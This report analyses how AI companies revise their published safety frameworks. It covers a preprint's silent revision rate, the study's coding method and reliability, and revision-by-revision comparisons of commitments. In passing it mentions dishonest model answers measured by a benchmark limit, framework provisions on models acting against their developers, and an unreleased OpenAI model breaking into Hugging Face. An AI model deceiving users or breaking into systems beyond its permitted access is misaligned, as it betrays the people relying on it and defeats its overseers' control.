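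Press reports, like Watchtower's entries, are a poor guide to how often companies weaken their policies, because reporters also look for dramatic weakenings. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July the company began requiring public versions of those reports to show where it had removed material. Both changes made the policy stricter, and neither produced a headline like Lovely's.

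Openness also affects which companies get caught. Three of the weakenings described above involve Anthropic, two involve OpenAI and one involves Google. None involves xAI, which does not explain its revisions. Anthropic makes more specific promises than most of its rivals and keeps old versions of its policies online, so critics can quickly find deleted sentences.

Counts of reported cases can make the more open of two developers look worse. Suppose one developer makes 60 material changes in a year, leaves 3 out of its changelogs, and keeps every old version on its website. Reporters find all 3. Another developer makes 20 material changes, leaves out 15, and deletes its old versions. Reporters find 1. The first developer gets more bad press, although it omitted 5% of its changes and the second omitted 75%. To compare them fairly, somebody would have to check every change in every revision.

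Individual reports also contain mistakes. Lovely had to clarify the article about the redline, and the forum user who relied on it had to issue a retraction. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but left out the framework's conditions. OpenAI would have to judge that the overall risk did not meaningfully increase, admit publicly that it was adjusting its safeguards, and keep them more protective than its rival's. Readers could catch each of these errors because the texts were public.

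### Does exposure discourage promises?

Some people who worry about AI risk think this kind of reporting does harm, because watchdogs focus on companies whose promises are specific enough to check rather than on companies that promise nothing. If each exposed edit damages a company's reputation, its lawyers will advise it to write a vaguer framework next time. One commenter under Lovely's article called it "far worse" that other companies neither admitted the risks nor had reasonable protections. On this view, a company that makes ten real commitments and breaks two is still better than one that makes none.

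Watchdogs could publish a table with a row for each safety practice, recording whether each company never promised it, promised it, or carried it out. A company that made a promise and fell short would then still rank above one that stayed silent. But many commitments are so vague that a company can keep them while doing very little, so the table would give companies too much credit unless watchdogs also graded the strength of each promise.

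Another answer is that exposing silent changes punishes companies for not disclosing a change, rather than for having made the promise. A company can still loosen a rule and avoid this criticism by adding one line to its changelog. Adler's response to OpenAI fits this argument, because he criticised the missing test and praised the company for updating its framework at all.

Disclosing a change often doesn't spare a company criticism. OpenAI announced in its change log that it would stop tracking the risk of AI persuasion under the framework, and that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model. Fortune put the persuasion change in its headline, and Goldman and Kahn quoted at least four critics of the two announced changes. They quoted only one critic of the unlisted change to testing, which got a few lines. Anthropic published a redline of its narrower security standard,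 and the researcher who found it still accused the company of acting "quietly". A company that studied this coverage might conclude that disclosing a loosened rule brings more criticism than leaving it out of the change log.

Critics can weaken that incentive by saying in each report whether the company disclosed the change, and by using words like "quietly" only for changes it didn't disclose. They could still criticise a loosened rule on its merits.

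A company that regards its framework as its current best plan can call it a plan. Anthropic wrote "commit" in 2023, and Lovely's complaint depends on that word. According to the objection, companies will switch to the weaker word, "plan", and some readers would then lose a promise they valued. But a firm promise can be useful even if the company later revises it, because outsiders can hold the company to it in the meantime. Lovely acknowledged that Anthropic appeared to be following through on most of its commitments and had put substantial protections in place for Claude Opus 4 before it was certain they were necessary.

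## Measuring every revision: the silent revision rate

In a preprint posted in September 2026 and revised on 3 November, Zhu made the full count that press reports can't provide. This count gives the silent revision rate, which is the share of material changes in a revision that the company's own account does not identify.

In the November version of the study, the rate is 64% on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. The strict reading counts a change as silent unless the company's account says what changed. The lenient reading counts it as silent only if the account doesn't mention the subject at all. In the version from two months earlier, the rates were 67% and 53%, so the strict rate barely changed while the lenient rate fell by almost half.

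### From 19 revisions to 710 rows

The twelve companies issued 19 new labelled versions of their frameworks, and Zhu traced the changes in 12 of them. Five of the other seven were Anthropic versions published with redlines, which Zhu treats as fully disclosed. Zhu also left out Anthropic's step from version 2.0 to 2.1 and Google DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0, although both companies had published an account. Four of the 12 traced revisions are xAI's. There was no account of these to check, so Zhu could record what changed but could not calculate a rate. The rate therefore covers eight revisions, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver.

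Zhu matched the commitments in the old and new versions of each framework, as described earlier, and gave each commitment one of six outcomes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Retained | "We will publish our test results" becomes "Our test results will be published by us" |
| Strengthened | The company must publish results within 30 days instead of 90 |
| Weakened | The company must publish results within 90 days instead of 30 |
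| Removed | The promise to publish results has gone |
| Relocated | The promise survives only in a separate document or a list of recommendations |
| Added | The company promises for the first time to publish results |

Zhu ranked verbs by strength to judge whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice ranked highest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage".

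Zhu considered three other definitions of a material change and rejected them. Counting every edit would have filled the list with rewording. Looking only at verbs would have missed changes to who must act or what follows from a test result. Using Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria, which measure how good a framework is, could have missed changes to promises that the criteria don't cover.

The exercise produced 710 rows, of which 173 are new commitments and about 537 are existing ones. The same promise can appear in several rows. For example, a sentence that xAI kept through all four of its revisions appears four times, once for each chance xAI had to change it.

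### The strict and lenient rates

Zhu sorted the material changes into the three groups described earlier: announced, partly announced and silent. A general statement could count as an announcement if it gave the direction of the change. For example, "We have shortened all our reporting deadlines" would count as announcing every shortened deadline in the document.

The two rates differ only in where they put the partly announced changes:

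Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The counts below come from the November version.

| | All eight revisions | Microsoft's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes | 392 | 21 |
| Announced | 140 | 3 |
| Partly announced | 134 | 5 |
| Silent | 118 | 13 |
| Strict rate | (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64% | (13 + 5) ÷ 21 = 86% |
| Lenient rate | 118 ÷ 392 = 30% | 13 ÷ 21 = 62% |

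Companies therefore announced 36% of the material changes, hinted at 34%, and did not mention 30%. A regulator with staff to follow up every hint could use the lenient rate, since a vague entry at least tells them where to look. The strict rate is more accurate for a journalist or customer who will read only the changelog.

Both rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If the imaginary developer promised that outside experts would review its tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, then deleted that sentence without announcing it, a reviewer could count one silent change or three. To test this effect, Zhu regrouped the changes by section of the old document and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

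Counting by section favors the companies. If a developer loosened five rules in a section and listed one, the other four would not be counted. In the September version, Zhu also tried counting a section as silent if most of its changes were, and the strict rate rose back to 66%. Overall, the companies' accounts leave half to two-thirds of the changes at least partly undescribed, and don't mention even the subject of a fifth to a third.

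Zhu gives each rate a margin of uncertainty. For 252 of 392 changes, the formula Zhu uses gives a range of about 59% to 69%. The formula treats the changes as independent, but whether the 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy were mentioned depended on a single announcement. Because the changes come from only eight revisions, the real uncertainty is wider.

### What moved between September and November

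After the September version, Zhu repeated the coding three times, re-examined rows, and had 249 disputed rows recoded blind. The table compares the main figures.

| Measure | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes with an account | 383 | 392 |
| Strict rate | 67% | 64% |
| Lenient rate | 53% | 30% |
| Strict rate by section | 49% | 49% |
| Lenient rate by section | 34% | 20% |
| Weakenings silent on the strict reading | 75% | 70% |
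| Strengthenings silent on the strict reading | 50% | 52% |
| Changes to existing commitments that loosen them | 77% | 75% |

The number of silent changes fell from 203 to 118, while partly announced ones rose from 54 to 134. Zhu's earlier review of the first set of codes for the September version had already moved 46 changes from silent to partly announced, and none the other way. Each closer look at the accounts found hints that the previous one had missed.

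The strict rate still holds because it counts silent and partly announced changes together, so moving a change between those groups doesn't affect it. The revised share of changes that went entirely unmentioned is 30%, which replaces the 53% reported in September.

### Differences between companies

The September version has the most complete breakdown by revision. The later recoding changed individual counts slightly, so the rates below are approximate.

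| Revision | Form of account | Words | Separate items | Material changes | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 358 | 6 | 27 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 4,710 | 11 | 76 | 57% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Itemised | 1,971 | 12 | 41 | 61% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 1,353 | 7 | 80 | 69% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 863 | 3 | 30 | 73% |
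| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 73% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 2,139 | 3 | 22 | 77% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 291 | 6 | 21 | 81% |

Every company fully identified fewer than half of its material changes. The table is weak evidence for ranking companies. Microsoft's rate rose from 81% to 86% in November because a single change moved from announced to partly announced. With 21 changes, the plausible range for its rate is about 65% to 95%. Two Google DeepMind revisions, seven months apart, have one of the higher rates and the lowest rate in the table.

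xAI does not appear in the table at all, which is misleading. The company that tells the public least about its revisions has no silent revision rate, while companies that publish an incomplete changelog get a bad one. Counting all of xAI's roughly 87 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate for the whole collection from 64% to 71%, and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%.

Companies were also more likely to mention changes to some subjects than to others. In the September version, 77% of changes to governance (who decides and who oversees) were silent on the strict reading, compared with 73% of changes to testing methods and 52% of changes to which risks the company tests for. Zhu draws no conclusion from these gaps, since each subject has only a few dozen changes, but they fit the idea that changelog writers focus more on what a model might do than on governance.

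### Does a list beat a blog post?

In September the strict rate was 74% for revisions that a company explained in prose and 63% for those with an itemised changelog. The comparison covers only three prose explanations and five changelogs, although the difference would have been statistically significant on a standard test if Zhu had treated each of the 383 changes as independent.

Zhu therefore used a permutation test. If the form of the account made no difference, the labels "narrative" and "itemised" would be interchangeable among the eight revisions. Zhu calculated the gap for all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight "narrative". In four of them, the gap was at least as wide as the real one, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. On the lenient reading, the two forms were almost level, at 54% and 52%. The November version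 does not establish a difference either.

The length of the account seems to matter even less. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 identified a larger share of the changes than Anthropic's 14,274-word account of version 3.0. Revisions whose accounts listed more separate items tended to have lower silent revision rates, but a pattern that strong could easily arise by chance among eight revisions. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items and are at opposite ends of the table.

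The claim that redlines are best depends partly on Zhu's definition, which assigns them a silent revision rate of zero before any are checked. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1, the only one Zhu checked in full, has a rate of zero on the lenient reading. But it doesn't state the direction of two of the five material changes, so its strict rate would be 40% under the test for changelog entries. A reader who sees both wordings side by side can usually work out the direction.

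### Before and after California's law

The strict rate was 60% for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and 67% for those completed afterwards. The law's requirement to justify material modifications has not visibly made companies' accounts more complete. Zhu doesn't claim that the law made them worse, and the comparison couldn't show that.

Three revisions fall before the date and five after it, and the two groups come mostly from different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver first revised their frameworks under a new label in 2026, so their earlier habits are unknown. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a revision on each side of the date. In September's figures, Anthropic rose from 57% to 73% and Google DeepMind fell from 73% to 56%.

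The later group also leaves out the period's best accounts of policy changes. Anthropic published redlines for four revisions between April and July 2026, and the 67% includes none of them. Only one of the four has been traced, so it is unknown how far they would lower the figure. The effect would depend partly on how many material changes they contain, and Anthropic's revision to version 3.1 had only five.

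### Three-quarters of what?

Of the changes Zhu found in existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a document with less force. This figure includes the xAI revisions, since the direction of a change can be judged without the company's own account of it. Most of the changes were of these kinds in nine of the 12 revisions in the September version, and the overall share stayed between 70% and 79% when any one company was excluded.

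The figure describes existing commitments only, and it is easy to misquote as "three-quarters of all changes weaken the frameworks". Companies also wrote 173 new commitments, which cannot appear as strengthened or weakened because they have no earlier version. The calculation looks different once they are included:

- Changes to existing commitments: 306, of which about 230 (75%) loosened them.
- New commitments: 173.
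- All material changes: 306 + 173 = 479, of which about 230 (48%) loosened a commitment.

Zhu's counts differ by one between two tables. The main results table lists 24 changes to existing commitments for Google DeepMind's version 3.0, and its rows add up to 307. An appendix table lists 23 for the same revision, and its rows add up to 306, the total Zhu uses in the text. Both percentages are the same with either count.

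Neither 75% nor 48% shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall. A new commitment to "consider" publishing a report counts the same as a new commitment to withhold a dangerous model. Nearly half of the additions came from Meta's version 2 (57) and Anthropic's version 3.0 (26). Naver's total is probably too high because Zhu compared its new framework with a short English summary of the old one, which may have left out some of the commitments counted as new.

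Zhu's treatment of mixed changes also raises the share. When a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu recorded it as weakened. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its review of safety evidence from general releases to all external ones, but replaced a corporate governance body with an unspecified governance "function" as the reviewer. Zhu first recorded this as a strengthening, then changed it to a weakening. The November version has 54 mixed changes. Even if all of them counted as strengthenings, the share of changes to existing commitments that loosened them would be much smaller, at about 58%, but still a majority.

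Of about 537 existing commitments, some 230 kept the same force after a revision, a similar number became looser or were removed from the framework, and roughly 75 became stricter.

### Are weakenings quieter?

Because companies could loosen many rules and still be open about it, Zhu compared how often each kind of change went unannounced. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings (including removals and relocations) were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In the September version, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's version 2.0.

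Several of the comparisons rest on small numbers, so seven out of eight is less convincing than it sounds, even though a fair coin would land heads seven or more times in eight tosses only about one time in 28. OpenAI's revision had two strengthenings and Anthropic's version 3.0 had three. For Microsoft, seven of nine weakenings and three of four strengthenings were silent, and a different verdict on one weakening would have reversed the result.

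A more serious qualification is that the gap nearly disappears under the lenient reading, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Companies that loosened a rule were about as likely to mention the subject as companies that tightened one, but less likely to make the direction of the change clear. Partly announced changes, which mention the subject but not the direction, make up about 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. A typical example is "We adjusted the schedule for outside reviews."

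Zhu's rule for mixed changes may produce part of this gap. If a company tightened a rule in one respect, loosened it in another, and announced only the tightening, the change would count as a partly announced weakening. Analyzing the 54 mixed changes separately would show how much of the gap they explain.

### Two explanations for the gaps

Zhu considers two theories from the study of organisations. One comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite evidence of a fault. It holds that in a large organisation, each specialist sees only part of what is happening and nobody sees the whole. Applied to a changelog, the theory predicts that the people who planned a revision will list the changes they planned and omit those that came from other teams or from redrafting. These omissions would not depend on whether a change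 made the company look good.

The other theory holds that organisations present an image to outsiders that is only loosely connected to what they do. Zhu takes it from John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who described the pattern in 1977, and from Nils Brunsson's later work on organisational hypocrisy. The theory predicts that a company that wants its framework to look rigorous will describe new protections prominently and say less about the rules it has relaxed.

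Since weakenings were more often silent on the strict reading, Zhu concludes that the evidence fits the display theory better. Zhu adds that the evidence does not show intent, because the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they designed and so remember to mention them.

Another ordinary cause could skew the record in the same direction. A writer who drafts a changelog with the new framework open will see every added paragraph, but nothing on the page will remind them of a deleted one. In September's figures, 83% of removed commitments went unannounced on the strict reading, the highest share of any common outcome. This can't be the whole explanation, because commitments that stayed in the text in a weaker form went unannounced 71% of the time, compared with 50% for strengthenings.

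The gap nearly disappears on the lenient reading, which weakens the case for the display theory but doesn't refute it. A company that wanted to hide a weakening altogether would avoid the subject, and companies did not avoid the subject noticeably more often for weakenings. A company that wanted to present a weakening favourably might well mention the subject and leave out the direction, as Google DeepMind did when it called its definitions "sharpened". But a writer summarising in a hurry could also use phrases like that.

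### Who did the coding

Zhu, the study's only author, designed the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the result. Every other coder was a language model from the Claude family, made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Anthropic's two revisions account for 162 of the 383 changes in the September version, more than any other company's.

There is no sign that Claude judged Anthropic more leniently. In September's figures, the two Anthropic revisions were 57% and 73% silent on the strict reading, one below and one above the overall 67%. A stronger check would be to give the same rules and texts to another company's model and to people with no stake in the answer. Repeated runs can't replace that check if they use related models, which may agree only because they share the same misreadings.

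For the first version, a program confirmed that all 2,130 quoted fields matched the original texts, so the model had not invented any quotations. Zhu then went through 244 of the 710 rows by hand, including every material change about which the model had low confidence, and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and correcting one. At that rate about ten of the 466 would be wrong, although a sample of 45 can't rule out as many as 50 errors. Zhu also adopted six clarifications to the rules after seeing the model's first attempt, then rechecked the rows they affected. One clarification, that a changelog line without a direction counts as partly announced, directly affects the difference between the two rates.

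The November version includes a measure of how far different coders agreed. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advises researchers to rely on results above 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. When coders judged how fully companies had announced their changes, alpha was about 0.85 across all rows. But many rows required no real decision, because the commitment had not changed or the company had published no account. On the rows where a coder had to choose between announced, partly announced and silent, alpha was between 0.60 and 0.71, which is near or below the bottom of Krippendorff's tentative range.

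The strict rate depends on the line between announced and partly announced changes, which the coders had particular trouble drawing. Readers could reasonably disagree about the Naver press release described earlier, for example. The lenient rate depends on the line between partly announced and silent changes, which moved so much between September and November. The safest conclusion is that most material changes, counted one by one, are missing or unclear in the companies' accounts. The rates are not reliable enough to support a claim that one company discloses five points more than another.

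### No yardstick from other industries

Nobody knows whether 64% is high. Zhu acknowledges that the study has no comparison group. Banks, drug companies and airlines also revise their published policies, and researchers who traced those revisions commitment by commitment might find just as many omissions.

The closest precedent for the method is a study of privacy policies. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Mayer and colleagues, 2020; presented at a conference in 2021) assembled 1,071,488 English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites, covering over two decades. Its automated analysis found that the policies had doubled in length, become harder to read, and consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. Zhu borrowed the idea of reconstructing a document's history from archived copies, but reads a few dozen documents closely instead of processing a million by machine.

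The privacy collection alone doesn't give a comparison rate, because it lacks the companies' own descriptions of their changes. It may also miss some changes. *More Data Types More Problems* (2023), a later study that reused the collection, counted an average of 8.4 copies per website between 1997 and 2019, so a policy could change several times between one copy and the next. Still, a team could take the privacy policies of twenty large companies, collect their update emails and notices, and apply Zhu's rules to them.

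The closest study of disclosure itself is Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026). It examines 14 policy updates at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, nearly all from August to December 2025, and sorts them by how much notice users got, through which channel, and whether users could refuse. Facebook gave users more than two months' notice, by email, in the app and in a press release, of a change to how it uses their conversations with AI. YouTube removed colloidal silver from a list of harmful substances without any notice outside the policy text. LinkedIn changed its privacy policy on AI training in the United States without announcing it even in the policy text.

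Seven of the 14 updates came with no advance notice. This proportion isn't comparable to Zhu's figures, because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate different kinds of disclosure, so it doesn't show how often platforms give notice. They also measured something different from Zhu, since a platform can announce a new policy two months early and still not list what changed. At least one update is misclassified. YouTube announced it 15 days in advance, but it appears in the column for notice of 30 days or more.

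### Checking Zhu's work

No outside team appears to have replicated or rebutted the study so far, which is unsurprising for a preprint two months old. The September version was under review at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The closest thing to a correction is Zhu's own recoding. The analysis program has an option that restores the codes from before the recoding, so anyone can see how each figure changed. Zhu has promised to log later corrections with a date and a reason.

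Other researchers can download the framework files, the companies' accounts, the coding rules and the full sheet of 710 rows, with every verdict and the passages behind it. Running the program on the sheet reproduces the published percentages exactly. Recreating the sheet from scratch would give somewhat different verdicts, because Zhu did not fix the settings that control how much the language model's answers vary from run to run.

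Human coders who had not seen Zhu's results could begin with the 249 disputed rows, where a different reading is most likely to change the rates. They could also trace the two untraced revisions that had ordinary accounts, Anthropic's 2.1 and Google DeepMind's 2.0, which would raise the number of revisions used to calculate the rate from eight to ten.

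## Successive frameworks compared: which commitments lasted

The silent revision rate measures how much companies leave out of their accounts, but it doesn't show which commitments survived. That requires tracing each commitment from one framework to the next, which Zhu's counts make possible for every company that has revised its framework. In the table, "same force" is what remains after subtracting the commitments that became looser or stricter. "Loosened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to a weaker document.

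| Revision | Old commitments | Same force | Loosened | Tightened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 73 | 16 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 41 | 9 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 15 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 33 | 9 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 39 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
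| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 69 | 9 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 49 | 25 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 39 | 23 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 (2026) | 17 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

In six of the eleven revisions, fewer than 30% of commitments kept their force. The counts give equal weight to a promise to pause development and a promise to hold a meeting, so the wording of the changes matters more than the totals.

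### xAI: outside testing and the limit on dishonesty

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having external red teams test its safeguards. Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. In the August version, xAI wrote only that it "may also provide" unredacted copies of its publications to "vetted and qualified" red teams or to government agencies. Someone who reads a report about a safeguard learns what xAI chose to write, while someone who attacks the safeguard can find out whether it works.

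Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and also found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in places. For example, xAI had committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" but now wrote "we may notify". The edits lowered xAI's scores on five of the study's 65 criteria: outside verification of its protections, outside repetition of its safeguard tests, external audit, escalation procedures, and sharing information with other bodies.

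This comparison makes the August version look worse than it was. The February draft was largely placeholders, according to Gallagher, and Zhu found ten commitments that xAI tightened in August. The August version also introduced the 50% limit on dishonest answers, measured on the MASK benchmark.

That limit lasted ten months. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI justified this by saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with general criteria for each "systemic risk", so outsiders can no longer compare a MASK score with a published limit. "Systemic risk" is a term from European Union law, so xAI may have been rewriting its framework to fit the European code.

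### Google DeepMind: from specifics to general phrases

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues traced the following changes and recorded which scores fell as a result. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
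| Monitoring after release | A list of sources, including "misuse or misuse attempt incidents" | "post-market monitoring" | Checking that safeguards still work |
| Safety cases | "will be updated through red-teaming" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Checking that safeguards still work |
| AI research threshold | "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "from historical rates" | Definition of thresholds, risk tolerance |
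| Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |
| Competitors | No provision | The extra risk compared with rivals' models can help justify a release | Risk tolerance |

Google DeepMind also made its other thresholds less precise. For weapons, the old definition mentioned "dual-use scientific protocols", while the new one refers to "uplift in reference scenarios", so its meaning depends on which scenarios the company uses. For cyberattacks, the company merged two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks into one definition.

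Losing the "2x" may matter less than it seems, because the number followed "e.g." and Zhu's own rules let a company drop an illustrative example without making a material change. The dates mattered more because they gave outsiders a fixed baseline. "Historical rates" could include the fast progress of 2025, which would make a given speed-up look smaller.

Replacing the named councils probably hurt outsiders more than it helped the company. A journalist could ask who sat on the "AGI Safety Council" and whether it had met before a release, but nobody can ask that about an unnamed function. Google DeepMind may still use the same councils, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal process.

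### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is best known for dropping the company's pledge to pause unilaterally, which earlier revisions had already narrowed.

| Version | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures |
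| 2.0, October 2024 | To "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready |
| 2.2, May 2025 | To "pause training" if a new model matched one that required ASL-3 security before that security was in place |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay development and release as needed if it has a significant lead over its competitors |

In Anthropic's account of version 2.0, Zhu found no mention of the 2024 change. That version dropped the general promise to stop, sixteen months before the revision that made news. It still required any temporary protections to give the same assurance as the full ASL-3 standard, so it did not let Anthropic simply carry on.

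Under version 3.0, Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model." If Anthropic is unsure how close its rivals are, the promise doesn't apply. Several companies are developing similar models at once, so Anthropic would seldom have that evidence.

Anthropic also separated what it commits to do itself from what it recommends the whole industry do. In its announcement, it said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". Readers can now tell which protections Anthropic will provide alone and which it thinks require everyone to act. The drawback is that stronger protections that used to be promises are now recommendations.

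Other rules changed with less explanation. Version 2.2 required a full assessment when a model became notably better on risk-related tests (defined as a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute") or when six months' worth of improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0 instead requires Risk Reports every three to six months. Regular reports are easier for outsiders to check, but a sudden jump in ability no longer triggers an assessment by itself. Anthropic also removed a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances and a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu treats the announcement's general explanation as covering the removal of the deletion promise, but not the removal of the list.

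Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 as an example of how a company can explain a weakened commitment, while Zhu finds that Anthropic fully identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. Both judgements are fair, because Anthropic argued openly for its central change but published no redline, and a reader of the long announcement would miss many of the smaller changes.

### OpenAI's version 2

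In February 2025 OpenAI prepared a report for the Paris summit on its progress with the voluntary commitments it had made at Bletchley and Seoul (OpenAI, 2025). The framework described in the report was still the beta of December 2023. Less than ten weeks later OpenAI replaced it with version 2, in which only nine of the beta's 41 commitments kept their force.

OpenAI made outside access and audits of its evaluations optional, so outsiders lost most of their guaranteed role. It also dropped the beta's "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a loss, because almost no company now commits to looking for risks outside a fixed list. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the removal of the related "unknown unknowns" category, arguing that it never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

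The same post credits version 2 with improving on the beta, which had a single sentence on models that act against their developers' intentions. Version 2 covers this risk when OpenAI uses a model internally, including significant AI agents that are never released. That looks farsighted after July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. But version 2 requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the post objects that this standard would be right for any model at any level of danger, so it commits OpenAI to very little.

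### Rules that depend on competitors

Several companies now tie their rules to what their rivals do. Under version 2, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added its provision on competitors five months later. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, because the added risk "attributable to us would be small". Meta's thresholds applied only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

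The argument for these clauses is that a company's caution protects nobody if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, adds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

If each developer may relax its protections to match a rival's, the least careful company could end up setting everyone's standards. Suppose three developers have protections that rate 8, 6 and 3 out of ten. The first two could both drop to 3 without breaking their own rules, and customers could then get dangerous help from three companies instead of one. OpenAI's clause limits the drop by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but under a clause like that the developer at 8 could still drop to 4.

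*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a different reason to welcome OpenAI's clause. Its author doubts that OpenAI would really stay more protective than its rivals, but thinks the clause makes it easier for the company to admit its safeguards are inadequate. Without that option, a company might be more tempted to pretend its safeguards were good enough.

### Revisions that tightened more than they loosened

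Two large revisions in April 2026, by contrast, tightened more commitments than they loosened. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework tightened 10 commitments, loosened 6 and added 11. Version 2 of Meta's framework, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, tightened 13, loosened 11 and added 57, which is more than the whole previous version contained.

These revisions are evidence that frameworks sometimes get stronger. Google DeepMind's is the more striking, because its previous revision loosened 17 commitments and tightened seven. But on Zhu's strict reading, the company clearly announced eight of the ten commitments it tightened in the newer revision and none of the six it loosened.

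Meta's best-known weakening is also less clear-cut than its changelog suggests. In the changelog, the policy for "high" risk models changes from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But the old framework also required Meta to reduce such a model's risk to a moderate level, which implied that Meta might release it later. The new one requires "strong additional evidence" that the protections can withstand attack. Zhu therefore recorded the change as mixed, and it counts as a weakening only because of the rule for mixed changes.

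### The versions in force in December 2026

The table gives the latest version Zhu lists for each company. The list runs to September 2026, so it would miss anything published later.

| Company | Latest version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| Naver | 2.0 | 7 July 2026 |
| xAI | Unnumbered | 30 June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | 2 | 7 April 2026 |
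| Microsoft | Unnumbered | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 (file replaced in June 2025) |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, NVIDIA | First version | February 2025 |
| Magic | 1.0 | July 2024 |

The last five companies have never issued a second version, so all their written commitments remain. Their rules may still work, or nobody there may have looked at them since publication. Zhu's copies of the G42 and Magic frameworks came from the Internet Archive rather than the companies.

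OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported OpenAI's view that the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. The 2023 date fits the framework's overall approach better than its commitments, most of which OpenAI had changed in 2025.

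Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, appears to remain current in December 2026. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and linked to Version 2 as the source of that threshold. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but no update had appeared. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new practices, including safety cases and training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, written for legal compliance, in which it says it will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework.

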